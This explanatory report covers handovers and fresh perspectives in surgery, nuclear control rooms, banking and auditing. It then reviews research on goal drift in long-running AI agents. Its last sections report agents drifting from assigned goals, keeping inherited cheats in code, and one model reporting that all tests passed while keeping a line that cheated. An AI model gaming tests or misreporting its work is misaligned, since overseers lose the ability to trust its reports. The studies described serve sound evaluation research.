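Research on incubation, the practice of leaving an unsolved problem and coming back to it, is closer to the programmer's night at home. *Does Incubation Enhance Problem Solving?* (Sio and Ormerod, 2009) combined 117 studies in which some people took a break from a problem and others worked straight through. Breaks improved performance by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 61st percentile. They helped most on problems that call for many different ideas. On some word puzzles, an undemanding activity during the break worked better than rest, which suggests that breaks do more than restore energy.

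One common explanation for why time away from a problem (incubation) helps people solve it is that they forget misleading ideas. A solver who starts with such an idea keeps returning to it, but it comes to mind less readily after a break. If this explanation is right, breaks would help correct fixation errors.

This explanation implies that a pause alone would not help an AI agent. If the harness stops for eight hours and then sends the same text to the same weights, the misleading idea is still in the model's context window. To imitate incubation, an engineer would have to change what the model reads.

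Most of the incubation studies measured whether people solved a problem they knew they had not solved. The programmer who has misread a date format thinks her work is fine, and these studies don't show that a break would help her find the error.

### Breaks during surgery

Operating theatres are one of the few places where researchers can compare breaks with complete changes of staff. Anaesthetists, who monitor an unconscious patient for hours, commonly hand over to a colleague for a short break and then return. In *Intraoperative Care Transitions Are Not Associated with Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, Terekhov, Ehrenfeld and colleagues (2016) studied 140,754 cases from 2005 to 2014. They tested whether the number of handovers and breaks in a case was associated with death in hospital or a major complication, controlling for the patient's age and general health and the type and length of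 the operation.

Zou, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes?*, found that the odds of death or a major complication were about 7% lower in cases with breaks (odds ratio 0.933, 95% confidence interval 0.890 to 0.977). If 10 in every 100 patients had such an outcome without a break, about 9.4 in 100 would have one with a break. The odds ratio for each additional handover was 0.957, but its interval ran from 0.895 to 1.022, so the data show no clear effect in either direction.

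The difference in outcomes with breaks is small enough that anaesthetists' choice of which cases to take them in might explain it. *Should Anesthesiologists and Surgeons Take Breaks During Cases?* (Scarlet and Dreesen, 2020) reports anaesthetists' view that a break often makes most sense in the middle of an operation, when a case that is running smoothly mainly needs monitoring. An anaesthetist whose patient is bleeding heavily is unlikely to take a break. Breaks would then be associated with good outcomes even if they had no effect, and statistical controls for the patient's health before surgery would not fully remove the problem.

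If breaks do help, it may be because someone new to the case looks at it, rather than because the anaesthetist rests. Scarlet and Dreesen found only two studies that looked at relief breaks separately from permanent handovers. Both favoured the breaks, and in several cases the temporary clinician spotted a problem that the first had overlooked. Of the benefits of breaks in these studies, catching overlooked problems depends least on anybody being tired.

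A colleague who takes over for a break may notice what the first person has stopped seeing, but may also miss a danger that only the case's history would reveal. In *Understanding the perceptions and experiences of Certified Registered Nurse Anaesthetists regarding handovers*, one nurse said that in the handover for a 15-minute break "you're given the bare minimum". Some surgeons, who stay at the table throughout, also find the handover distracting.

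Surgeons' own breaks come closer to testing the effect of rest without a second person. In two trials that Scarlet and Dreesen describe, surgeons paused briefly to stretch and rest without leaving the operating room. They felt better physically, and the operations did not take significantly longer. Serious complications were too rare in both trials to show whether the pauses affected patients.

### Losing one's place

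A pause can cause errors. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought* (2014), Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick had people carry out a fixed sequence of steps and occasionally interrupted them with a short typing task. Interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds doubled the rate of sequence errors, such as skipping or repeating a step, immediately afterward, and interruptions of 4.4 seconds tripled it.

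The interruptions made participants lose track of which step they were on. They made no more errors of other kinds than usual, so the interruptions had not made them generally careless. Errors from losing track are easy to overlook because the steps a person does perform look correct, and the mistake is a missing step.

The timing of a break therefore matters as much as its length. If the programmer takes a phone call after copying a table of customer records but before comparing it with the original, she may come back believing she has done both. If she finishes the comparison and writes down the next step before answering, she has much less to remember. An agent's context window normally holds a record of each command it has run, so a pause in the harness would not make it lose its place this way unless compaction removed the record.

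## What happens when another person takes over

At four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps stopped supplying water to the steam generators of a reactor at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds. Pressure had built up in its cooling system, so a relief valve opened to let some out. The valve should have closed 13 seconds after the pumps stopped, but it stuck open, and the reactor's cooling water escaped through it for two hours and 22 minutes.

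The operators thought the valve had closed because a light on their panel showed that the power holding it open had gone off. Meanwhile, steam was forming in the reactor and pushing water into the pressuriser, a tank that regulates the system's pressure. The operators saw the level rising there and thought the reactor had plenty of water. Their training had taught them not to let the tank fill completely, so they cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water.

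Brian Mehler, a shift supervisor, got a phone call at home at about five. Seven weeks later he described what followed in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *IE TMI Investigation Interview of Mr. Brian A. Mehler* (1979). When he reached the control room, the pressure was roughly 900 pounds per square inch, less than half its normal level, yet the pressuriser was full. He concluded that steam had collected in the pipes leaving the reactor. He thought the pressure was not recovering because either a valve was open or the pressuriser's heaters weren't working. A colleague checked the heaters' circuit breakers and found them in order. Mehler called up the temperatures at the relief valves, and the stuck valve was about 26 degrees hotter than the other two. He told the shift foreman to close the block valve, a backup on the same line, and the pressure began to rise.

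Mehler was due to supervise the plant's other reactor that day, and he came in early because the normal procedure after any automatic shutdown was to call a second supervisor. He was not taking over at the end of anyone's shift, and he would have been called however alert the night crew felt. The accident is therefore evidence for a planned second look, but it provides little evidence about the value of people going home when they are tired.

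It is unclear how much of the credit belongs to Mehler. An engineer from the company that supplied the reactor had asked about the block valve in a phone call shortly after six. One operator testified at one point that an incoming supervisor suggested closing it, and at another that the crew closed it because they could think of nothing else to try. Mehler's arrival time is also unclear. His interviewer put it at about 5:45, but Mehler said he had been there for only about fifteen minutes when the pressure started to rise, which would put his arrival shortly after six.

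Closing the valve also came too late to prevent serious damage, because the top of the reactor core was already out of the water. It corrected only one of the crew's two mistakes. Nobody turned the emergency pumps back up for almost another hour, and Mehler told the investigators that he had not looked at the flow from them.

### Why a newcomer may see the error

The crew had made a fixation error. They went on believing that the relief valve was closed despite plenty of evidence that it was open. One of the plant's procedures listed a drain pipe temperature of 200°F as a sign that the valve was open. The supervisor on duty remembered readings of around 230°F, and the records show that they reached 285°F. But the pipe often ran hot because one of the valves leaked slightly, and he thought the extra heat was left over from when the relief valve first opened. Eleven minutes into the accident,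 an alarm signalled high water in the sump of the reactor building, which the open valve would also have explained. An operator recommended switching off the sump pumps because he didn't know where the water was coming from.

*Handoff strategies in settings with high consequences for failure* (Patterson, Roth and colleagues, 2004) cites earlier research in which a fresh perspective made people more likely to detect fixation errors. One likely reason is that a newcomer has not yet explained the evidence away. Mehler ordered the valve closed before he learned that the crew had already checked the same temperatures and seen no difference between them. If they had told him when he arrived, he might not have checked them himself.

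Another possible explanation is that Mehler had better data than the crew, as well as a fresh look. Mehler later suggested that the relief valves all emptied into one pipe, so heat from the stuck valve had warmed the sensors on the others. If so, the crew may really have seen no difference between the readings earlier on.

Other newcomers had missed the open valve. The plant's head of technical support arrived at about 4:45 and was struck by the combination of a full pressuriser and low pressure, which he had never seen, but he did not work out what it meant. At least two more colleagues from outside the night crew were in the control room when Mehler got there. Mehler had never seen steam collect in those pipes, but he knew it had happened once on another shift. That knowledge may have mattered as much as his late arrival. A fresh instance of the same AI model has no such advantage over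 the instance it replaces, because both have had the same training.

### What a careful handoff involves

Mehler could ignore what the crew had come to believe, but most people who take over a job need to know what their predecessor knows. Patterson and colleagues listed 21 strategies for passing on that knowledge and looked for them in field notes from 422 hours of observation at space shuttle mission control, two Canadian nuclear plants, an American railway dispatch centre and an ambulance dispatch centre in Toronto. They found 19 of the 21 in use in at least one place.

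A handoff that used all the main strategies would begin before the two people spoke. In mission control, the person leaving wrote a one-paragraph summary of the shift. The person arriving read the recent log entries and looked at the displays, which in the nuclear plants meant walking along the control panels to check the readings and alarms. The person arriving therefore started the conversation with some idea of what was going on and questions to ask.

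The two then talked face to face, usually for about ten minutes. Both raised topics, which made them less likely to miss something. Colleagues avoided interrupting, and the pair put off other work until they had finished. In mission control, the person leaving also explained the team's position on possible changes of plan. For example, one controller thought a power unit with a hydraulic leak should stay off during the shuttle's return to Earth, and said so in the handoff in case someone reopened the question on the next shift.

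Staff then transferred responsibility, making this visible by changing seats or taking over the headset. An ambulance dispatcher said it was "almost insulting" to plug in before the other person had handed over. If a critical task was under way, the person leaving usually finished it first. In mission control, this once took several hours because nobody had yet diagnosed a fault. Finally, mission control scheduled an hour for both people to work side by side, so the person leaving could correct anything their replacement had misunderstood.

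The two strategies nobody used were reading the information back to confirm it and covering the topics in the same order every time. Hospitals later built both into their handoff checklists.

Patterson and colleagues described what careful organisations do, but they did not test whether any of these strategies prevents errors. They also relied on notes that observers had taken for other purposes, so they may have missed some of what went on.

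The strategies exist because handovers can go wrong in many ways. Someone who takes over may have an incomplete picture of the system, be unaware of an important event, or drop a half-finished task. Patterson and colleagues also list an unwarranted shift in goals or priorities among the possible problems. Handing work over can therefore cause goal drift as well as expose it. Suppose the programmer gives the customer database to a colleague and mentions that she has been merging duplicates. The colleague may assume that merging duplicates is part of the job.

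Staff at mission control, an organisation that took handoffs unusually seriously, asked 75 questions during 16 shift changes. Only eight, an average of one for every two handoffs, were meant to detect errors, such as "Do you know that for sure?" With the others, staff opened a topic, asked for detail or confirmed that the newcomer had understood.

Most of the 21 strategies help the newcomer see the situation as their predecessor saw it. This protects against lost information, but it could also pass on a fixation error. The controller who inherited a position on the leaking power unit was ready to defend it, and would have been as ready to defend a mistaken one. Reading the logs and displays before the conversation offers some protection against inheriting an error, because the newcomer can form a view before hearing anyone else's. In the database example, the colleague would open a sample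 of the old records before the programmer explained what the date field meant.

### Counting the errors found and the errors caused

Jeffrey Cooper, a specialist in anaesthesia safety, counted the errors that a change of anaesthetist exposed and those it introduced. His team's first study, published in 1978, collected 359 preventable incidents from 47 interviews with anaesthetists at one American teaching hospital. Human error accounted for 82% of them. Early results from another hospital were similar in most respects but differed strikingly in that one anaesthetist relieving another had caused as many incidents as it had brought to light. Cooper's team suspected that the two hospitals transferred responsibility differently.

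A larger count gave a more favourable result. The *Summary Table of Intraoperative Handoff Studies* (2013) reports that Cooper's team reviewed 1,089 preventable errors and failures in 1982. In 28 of them, the relieving anaesthetist discovered and corrected an error, while in ten of them the relief was linked to causing an error. This ratio of nearly three to one may overstate the benefit of changing people, because the two kinds of incident are not equally easy to notice. Someone who finds an empty gas cylinder on taking over remembers it. If the same person misses a remark about the patient's blood pressure, and the patient does badly two days later, perhaps nobody makes the connection. The count also doesn't show how serious the incidents were or how many reliefs had no effect.

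In *Tacit Handover, Overt Mishap*, Cooper and Kamdar (2010) looked back on this work and described a case in which a newcomer's ignorance did harm. A patient had a thin tube in his spine to drain fluid. When an anaesthetist tried to remove it, the tube stretched and would not come out. He and a neurosurgeon decided to try again under general anaesthetic, and both recorded the plan in the patient's notes. The next day's surgery ran late, and the anaesthetist who came on duty that evening did not know about the plan. She saw "Spinal Drain Removal" on the schedule, asked whether she could take the case, and was told only "yes". She pulled the tube while the patient was awake. It snapped, and the neurosurgeon had to operate to remove the piece left inside. The patient suffered no major consequences.

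The anaesthetist in that case had a completely fresh perspective, which led her to repeat something her colleague had already found to be dangerous. A newcomer needs the evidence but not necessarily the conclusions that earlier workers drew from it. "The tube stretched when I pulled it" is an example of evidence, whereas "the temperatures are normal" was a conclusion at Three Mile Island. In practice people mix the two and leave much of what they know unsaid. Cooper and Kamdar give the example of anaesthetists who each dilute drugs to their own preferred strength, so a colleague who takes over may assume the wrong concentration.

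### Handovers during surgery

Researchers have since compared patients whose anaesthetist handed over permanently to another with patients who had the same anaesthetist throughout. A 2026 meta-analysis by Zou and colleagues covered 14 such studies and more than a million patients. The adjusted risk ratio for the combined outcome of death in hospital or a serious complication was 1.44 with a handover (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.69). If 10 in every 100 patients had a bad outcome without a handover, about 14 in 100 would have one with it.

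That figure is hard to reconcile with the eight studies behind it. Zou and colleagues list the adjusted result of each. Six lie between 0.89 and 1.09, one is 1.44, and one, broken down into separate outcomes, ranges from 1.18 to 1.45. A pooled estimate is a weighted average, so it should fall well below 1.44. Perhaps the calculation used results that weren't adjusted for differences between patients. The results also vary far more than chance would explain, so any single average summarizes them poorly.

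Thirteen of the 14 studies were retrospective cohort studies, in which researchers look back through hospital records. The researchers did not assign the handovers, so patients who had one may have differed from the rest to begin with, for example by having longer operations. Suppose handovers have no effect on deaths, and a hospital performs 9,000 short operations, after which 2% of patients die, and 1,000 long ones, after which 10% die. Anaesthetists hand over in 5% of the short operations and half of the long ones, because long operations are more likely to run past the end of a shift. Of the 950 patients with a handover, 59 die, or 6.2%. Of the 9,050 without one, 221 die, or 2.4%. The death rate is about two and a half times as high among patients with a handover only because a larger share of them had long operations.

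Real records show the same pattern. *Association Between Handover of Anesthesiology Care and 1-Year Mortality Among Adults* (Sun, Jones and colleagues, 2022) covers 102,156 heart operations in Ontario, 1,926 of which involved a complete handover. Operations with a handover were more often long (63% lasted five hours or more, compared with 33% of those without) and more often emergencies (14.8% compared with 5.2%). Within 30 days, 6.9% of the patients with a handover had died, compared with 2.2% of the others.

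Sun and colleagues adjusted for these differences by giving more weight to patients whose characteristics were more typical of the other group. This made the two groups alike in age, illness, type and length of surgery, and much else. The gap in deaths within 30 days narrowed to 4.2% with a handover against 2.2% without, and the risk was still 1.89 times as high with a handover (95% confidence interval 1.41 to 2.54).

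Weighting can balance only what was recorded. The Ontario data included how long each operation took but not how well it was going. If a patient began to bleed heavily in the afternoon, the bleeding could both kill the patient and prolong the operation into the evening, when the anaesthetist's shift ended and a colleague took over. Bias could also run in the opposite direction. Zou and colleagues say anaesthetists try to avoid handing over during complex or urgent operations, which would make handovers look safer than they are.

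A randomised trial avoids these problems because chance decides who has a handover. The meta-analysis included only one such trial, *Effect of Intraoperative Handovers of Anesthesia Care on Mortality* (2022), led by Melanie Meersch-Dini of the University Hospital Münster. Twelve German centres randomised 1,817 patients, nearly all with severe illness, who were due to have major surgery lasting at least two hours. In one group, a new anaesthetist took over completely, typically about two hours and 24 minutes after the anaesthetic began. The other group had no handover.

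Within 30 days, 30% of the patients in the handover group had died, returned to hospital or had a serious complication, compared with 33% in the other group (odds ratio 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.72 to 1.10). If handovers raised the risk by 44%, about 46% of the handover group would have had one of these outcomes. The trial's results make an effect of that size very unlikely in patients like these.

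The German trial doesn't rule out a small harm. *Intraoperative Transitions of Anesthesia Care*, a cohort study of 135,810 patients at the Cleveland Clinic in Ohio, found an odds ratio of 1.08, which is inside the trial's interval. The result of the Terekhov study, which found no clear effect of permanent handovers, is also inside it. The trial is equally compatible with a benefit. Nineteen patients died in the handover group and 30 in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

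The trial also tested handovers in fairly favourable conditions. In a talk summarised by Rethinking Clinical Trials, an American research programme, Meersch-Dini said the trial excluded surgery at night and at weekends, when tiredness and stress may matter more. Each operating room also had a supervising anaesthetist, who looked after three or four rooms at once. According to a conference report from ESAIC, the European society for anaesthesiology and intensive care, the supervisors knew which patients were in the trial, but the anaesthetists in the room did not. A supervisor who knew about a handover might have watched it more closely.

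The trial deserves more weight than the cohort studies because it assigned handovers at random. It suggests that, in daytime surgery, changing the anaesthetist makes little difference to patients on average. Handovers may lose little information and expose few errors, or the harm from lost information may cancel out the benefit of exposing errors. A count of deaths and complications cannot distinguish between these possibilities. If the effects do cancel out, a better handover method could reduce the harm while keeping the benefit.

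### What structured handoffs changed

Neither the Cleveland Clinic nor the German hospitals used a standard procedure for handovers. The best-known attempt to introduce one in hospital wards is I-PASS, a checklist for doctors handing over patients at shift changes. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver, in which the doctor taking over restates what they have heard.

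*Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a review by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes two tests of the I-PASS checklist by its developers. They first introduced an earlier version on two children's wards, where medical errors fell from 33.8 to 18.3 per 100 admissions. They then revised the checklist and introduced it in nine training programmes for children's doctors. In that study, published in 2014 and covering 10,740 admissions, errors fell 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm fell from 4.7 to 3.3 cases per 100.

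This is the strongest evidence that the way people hand over work affects how many errors they make, but it has weaknesses. The researchers compared each hospital with its own earlier results, so other changes over the same period could have contributed. Besides a checklist, the doctors received a two-hour workshop, role-play practice, and feedback from senior colleagues who watched their handoffs, and the study cannot show which part helped. Three of the nine sites had no statistically significant reduction in errors, and one had more errors than before. The rates of medication errors, errors in procedures, falls and infections caught in hospital did not change.

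Later studies were less encouraging. The review found only two randomised trials of I-PASS, and neither detected a significant effect on patients. Both measured outcomes such as length of stay and preventable deaths, which an ordinary handoff error might not alter. The reviewers rated the evidence that I-PASS reduces errors as moderately certain, partly because its theory is convincing and similar methods have worked in fields such as aviation. They also noted that the benefits were harder to demonstrate when people outside the original team introduced the method.

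The evidence for SBAR, a simpler checklist covering situation, background, assessment and recommendation, is weaker. A German trial gave doctors in seven intensive care wards an extended version of it on a tablet computer. During the control periods, the doctors used an unrelated checklist on the same device. The researchers found no significant difference in deaths, length of stay or readmissions to intensive care. The doctors had received only brief instructions, so the trial may mainly show that a checklist achieves little without training.

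These checklists are designed to make sure information gets across. None of the five steps in I-PASS requires the incoming doctor to check whether the diagnosis is right. Restating the case may expose a gap in it, but a doctor can also restate a mistaken diagnosis perfectly. The fall in errors in 2014 is good evidence that careful communication reduces the harm a handoff causes, but the error counts cannot show whether it also makes the incoming doctor better at finding errors the outgoing doctor has already made.

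### When the person in charge is part of the problem

All of these methods assume that the person leaving wants the next one to know the truth, which banks cannot always assume. US bank regulators advise banks to make employees in sensitive jobs take at least two consecutive weeks away each year while someone else does their work. They reason that many frauds need constant attention. For example, a clerk who steals one customer's payment can hide the theft by crediting that customer with the next customer's money, then cover the second gap with a third payment, and so on. If the clerk is away for two weeks, the latest gap stays uncovered and a customer complains.

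The rule is meant to work by taking the accounts out of the clerk's control and having somebody else handle them. Whether the clerk rests is irrelevant. The rule achieves nothing if the clerk can log in while away or if the work simply piles up until the holiday is over. This reasoning is sound for frauds of this type, but it doesn't show how well the rule works in practice. Counting the frauds discovered during someone's leave wouldn't show that either, because the count would miss every fraud that went undetected during the two weeks and every one that the rule deterred.

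People can also hold on to a failing plan without hiding anything. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment, which Doering (2018) defines as the tendency to stay committed to a struggling investment despite clearly negative feedback on its performance. People may put in more money, or just more time and effort. Doering notes that researchers link this tendency to feeling personally responsible, and that personal ties between a lender and a borrower can therefore cause problems as well as help solve them.

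Escalation differs from the fixation error at Three Mile Island, where the operators did not know that the valve was open. A banker may know that a borrower has stopped paying, but writing off the loan would mean admitting that granting it was a mistake. If responsibility keeps the banker committed, a successor who did not grant the loan should find it easier to write off.

*Escalation at the credit window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) tested this idea with data from banks, because earlier research was mostly laboratory experiments and descriptive case studies. It found that after senior managers left, banks set aside more money for problem loans and wrote more of them off. The responsibility explanation predicts this, but the bad loans may instead have led to the departures, since a bank with many bad loans is more likely to replace its managers. Such a bank would also have had to recognise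 the losses eventually, whoever was in charge.

Sarkar, in *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks*, avoided this problem by studying banks in India whose chief executives left because they had reached retirement age, so the timing of their departures was unrelated to the bank's performance. The new chief executives still set aside more money for future bad loans and reduced lending. This is much stronger evidence that a change of person leads a bank to reassess its loans.

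It is less clear that the new chief executives were right. They had their own reasons to be gloomy about the loans, since losses reported in a new leader's first year look like the previous leader's fault and make later years look better by comparison. The banks' share prices fell after the changes, which could mean that investors had learned of real problems or that they disliked the cut in lending. To find out whether the successors judged the loans better, researchers would need to check how many of the marked-down loans eventually went unpaid. Similarly, the programmer's colleague might abandon a bad design more readily than she would, but might also throw out a good one because someone else made it.

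Rules on rotating auditors are based on similar reasoning. An auditor who has approved the same company's figures for years would have to question their own earlier judgement to object now, and may have become friendly with the managers. In the United States, the lead partner on a public company's audit must step aside after five years. The European Union generally requires banks, insurers and listed companies to change their audit firm after ten years, although member states can allow longer.

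The bank studies give these rules only indirect support, because a bank manager makes decisions while an auditor reviews other people's. Rotation also has the usual drawback of a handoff, since a new auditor knows less about the business and depends more on what its managers say, just when a fresh look is supposed to be most useful. The American rule limits this problem by replacing the person who signs off the accounts while letting the rest of the team stay. The European rule brings in people with no stake in the earlier approvals, but they have to learn the company from the beginning.

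## How agents go off course when nothing interrupts them

A bank manager may stand by a bad loan to avoid admitting a mistake. An AI agent has no reputation to protect, but its earlier work still influences what it does next, because the harness sends the model a record of that work with each new request.

During an overnight run on the customer records, this growing text could lead the agent away from its goal. The rule "delete nothing until I confirm" may have less effect once thousands of lines of tool output follow it. If the agent converts one date wrongly, it may convert the next the same way. It may also start merging duplicates to make the move easier, then keep looking for more long after that has stopped helping.

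### How instructions lose influence

A language model produces each new word by weighing the text in its context window, a process called attention. As the text grows, an instruction at the beginning is weighed against more and more other material. *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, a paper from September 2026, attributes this explanation to Li and colleagues, who found in 2024 that models departed significantly from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation.

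Instructions to leave something out can fade faster than instructions to include something. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, tested 12 models in a simulated debugging session. Each model started with eight rules, three that required something in every reply, such as an incident number, and five that prohibited something, such as bullet points. Mistral Large 3 followed the ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5, but in only 33% by turn 16. It included the incident number every time, so anyone who checked only for the number would have thought the model was still following all its instructions.

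The amount of text predicted these failures, while the number of turns had almost no effect of its own. One model, Gemma 4 31B, hardly ever broke a rule. All eight rules concerned formatting, and Gamage did not test whether adherence to a ban on deleting records would weaken in the same way.

Newer models do better on average. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, gave seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a rule to follow throughout a conversation. The share of replies that both obeyed the rule and answered the user's request was 90.9% at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. Individual models averaged from 62.4% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, which got worse over the conversation) to 100% (DeepSeek-v4-Flash).

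These models had seldom forgotten the rule when they broke it. Zhu and Yuan copied each conversation and asked the model in the copy to restate the rule. It could do so in 88.6% of the failures. Asking an agent to repeat its instructions is therefore a poor test of whether it is following them.

The 2024 finding no longer holds for every model in short conversations, but models still have trouble in longer ones. *SEQUOR* (2026), which tested models in 50-turn conversations, found that they obeyed even a single rule less and less often. When the user replaced the rule with a new one, performance returned to about its initial level, so the models could still follow a recent rule late in a long conversation. None of these tests came close to the length of an overnight run. Gamage's longest trials contained about 35,000 tokens, a small fraction of what an agent can process in a night.

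### When a means becomes the goal

An agent usually breaks its task into smaller goals, and it can get stuck on one of them. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose first search identified the actress it needed to answer a question. The agent then made three more searches about the same film instead of moving on.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, made the first systematic measurements of goal drift. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each manage a simulated investment fund. They instructed each agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies the fund owned. Each quarter, the agent received a budget and chose shares to buy and sell. Every share suited one goal or the other, so the researchers could measure drift from the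 agent's trades rather than from what it said its goal was.

In the first experiment, the agent received emails and news articles for 30 quarters that pressured it towards the other goal without directly telling it to change. The drift score was the share of the budget that the agent spent in line with its goal without pressure, minus the same share under pressure. If pressure cut the share from 80% to 60%, the score was 0.2.

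The four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was emissions. A more emphatic instruction, with the goal described as the agent's "one and only goal", greatly reduced drift in every model.

The second experiment tested whether an agent would keep pursuing a means when it should have switched to the goal. The agent had to make money until the fund reached a certain size, then notice for itself that it was time to switch to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of making money. Claude 3.5 Sonnet spent its budget correctly in all 240 runs, including those that began with 64 quarters of making money, which produced over 90,000 tokens of text.

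Models were more likely to keep the wrong shares than to buy more of them. Similarly, an agent in the database task would stop merging customer records when it returned to its original task, but would not undo the merges it had already made.

To look for the cause, Arike and colleagues then replaced the money-making phase with a single token repeated to the same length. Drift mostly fell well below its earlier level, so distance from the instructions was not enough to explain it. When they instead replaced the agent's earlier replies with random text, drift rose with the number of such replies. They took this as a sign that models imitate the pattern of their past behaviour. The evidence is only suggestive, because most correlations were not statistically significant. An agent that copied the random text would also have been unable to trade, which would have raised its drift score without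 any change of goal.

Results from Vending-Bench, in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business, also suggest that length alone doesn't explain why agents go off course. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, reports that every model had some runs that collapsed into loops, and that these collapses were not clearly connected to the context window filling up.

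### Inheriting drift from another agent

Between December 2025 and February 2026, Menon, Saebo and colleagues repeated the trading experiments with newer models (*Inherited Goal Drift*, 2026). They tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, and two versions each of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, one that answered directly and a thinking version that reasoned first.

With profit as the goal and pressure to cut emissions, all the newer models stayed at or near zero drift for 30 quarters. Only GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, drifted. Each experiment was run ten times. The instruction was even more explicit than the emphatic one in the 2025 study, which may explain part of the improvement.

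They then gave the newer models the history of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and had them manage the fund for ten more quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini model continued the drift and generally made it worse. The thinking versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but did not fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered. In a harder version, GPT-4o mini's history included a 32-quarter phase with a temporary goal, and only GPT-5.1 consistently got back to zero drift within the ten quarters.

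Many of the models in that harder test spent new money correctly but did not sell the shares they had inherited. In a similar run without an inherited history, Qwen3-235B called two of its own earlier purchases "severe underperformers" but kept them, saying "I have no explicit sell orders". Its instructions were to sell investments that no longer served the goal.

A model's own history can have the same effect. Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profit for 15 quarters, then changed the goal in its original instructions to cutting emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude model consistently kept pursuing profit. The thinking version of Claude usually switched, and in one run it wrote, "I've been doing the complete opposite of my mandate!"

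These results depend on the setting. The drifted history in the main takeover test came from a single GPT-4o mini run, and another history might have been easier or harder to resist. In a simulated emergency room, where the agent ranked patients, almost every model recovered after taking over from an agent under pressure, and only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably.

Resistance to pressure in one task is also a poor guide to resistance in another. GPT-5 mini resisted pressure in the trading simulation but drifted in the coding tasks described in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026). It was instructed to make a payment system faster by skipping a security check, while comments in the code contained arguments for keeping the check. By the ninth of 12 requests, it was breaking the instruction in every run. It drifted little when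 the instructions prioritised security and the comments supported speed. Pressure seems to work best when it pushes a model towards something its training already favours. An owner might welcome the extra security, but the agent was still departing from its assigned goal.

The newest models still do worse when they inherit problems from another model. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (November 2026) tested frontier models, the most capable ones available, on sessions in which a weaker model had done something wrong, such as cheating on a coding test or writing a false record. The frontier models passed 97% of the tasks when they started from scratch, but only 81% when they took over the weaker model's sessions.

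Most of the failures were in coding, where the models failed 56 of 165 takeovers. In 44 of those, the cheat was still in the final code. Many models pointed out that the cheat was wrong and kept it anyway. In one case, Claude Opus 5.5 dismissed a faulty test as a typo, kept the line of code that cheated on it, and reported that all the tests passed. GPT-6 Astra deleted the line and let the test fail.

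### How errors lead to more errors

Long tasks would be difficult even if an agent's earlier mistakes had no influence on its later ones. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects an error. Its chance of completing t steps without a mistake is p^t, and the number of steps it can complete with a 50% chance of success is:

ln(0.5) / ln(p)

If errors are independent, an agent with 99% accuracy per step has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing about 693 steps. A small improvement in accuracy therefore makes much longer tasks possible.

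The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant, but Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that it does not. They gave models a list of words with a number beside each, then supplied one word per turn and asked for a running total of their numbers. All but the smallest models almost always got the first turn right. But even Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake, and its accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on.

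To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With the length of the history held constant, the models became less accurate as the share of wrong answers rose. They call this effect self-conditioning. Larger models coped better with a long history of correct answers, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy.

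Thinking models did not show this effect. The thinking versions of Qwen3 were as accurate at turn 100 when all their previous answers were wrong as when all were right. Their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers, which may be why the errors didn't affect them. Training may also have contributed, because it rewards these models for correct results rather than likely continuations of a text.

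On harder problems, thinking offers less protection. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models an incorrect solution to a problem and asked them to check it before writing their own. On ten problems from a 2024 mathematics contest, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell from 52% to 18%. GPT-5's fell from 89% to 88%, and Gemini 3 Pro's stayed at 99%, though GPT-5 lost about six points on two other contests. The open models' accuracy usually still fell substantially when they were told that the solution was wrong. Their new attempts at an arithmetic puzzle also resembled the wrong solution more closely than attempts made without seeing it.

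In software work, errors persist in the files as well as in the text. *FeatureArc* (2026) tested coding agents on extending programs in stages. Agents passed 70.2% of stages that followed a success and 22.6% of those that followed a failure. The study traced 72.9% of failures in later stages at least partly to defects left over from earlier ones, though some of the gap would exist anyway because some programs are harder than others.

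*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined failed runs from several agent systems. In 74 of 95 runs, an agent kept and reused an error, such as a mistaken fact or a faulty plan. Drift appeared in 36. The study selected failed runs, so it cannot show how often agents notice an error and recover.

In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) identified 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs of agents using websites and office software. The agents corrected 725 of these errors without help, often within a few steps. The recovery rate was 55% in the desktop tasks, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5, and 33% in the web tasks, which used GPT-5. The records of the web tasks had no screenshots, which may have made some recoveries harder to confirm.

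Duan and colleagues also found that recovering from one error can help an agent recover from later errors of the same type. An agent's history can therefore contain useful corrections as well as bad examples, and clearing it removes both.

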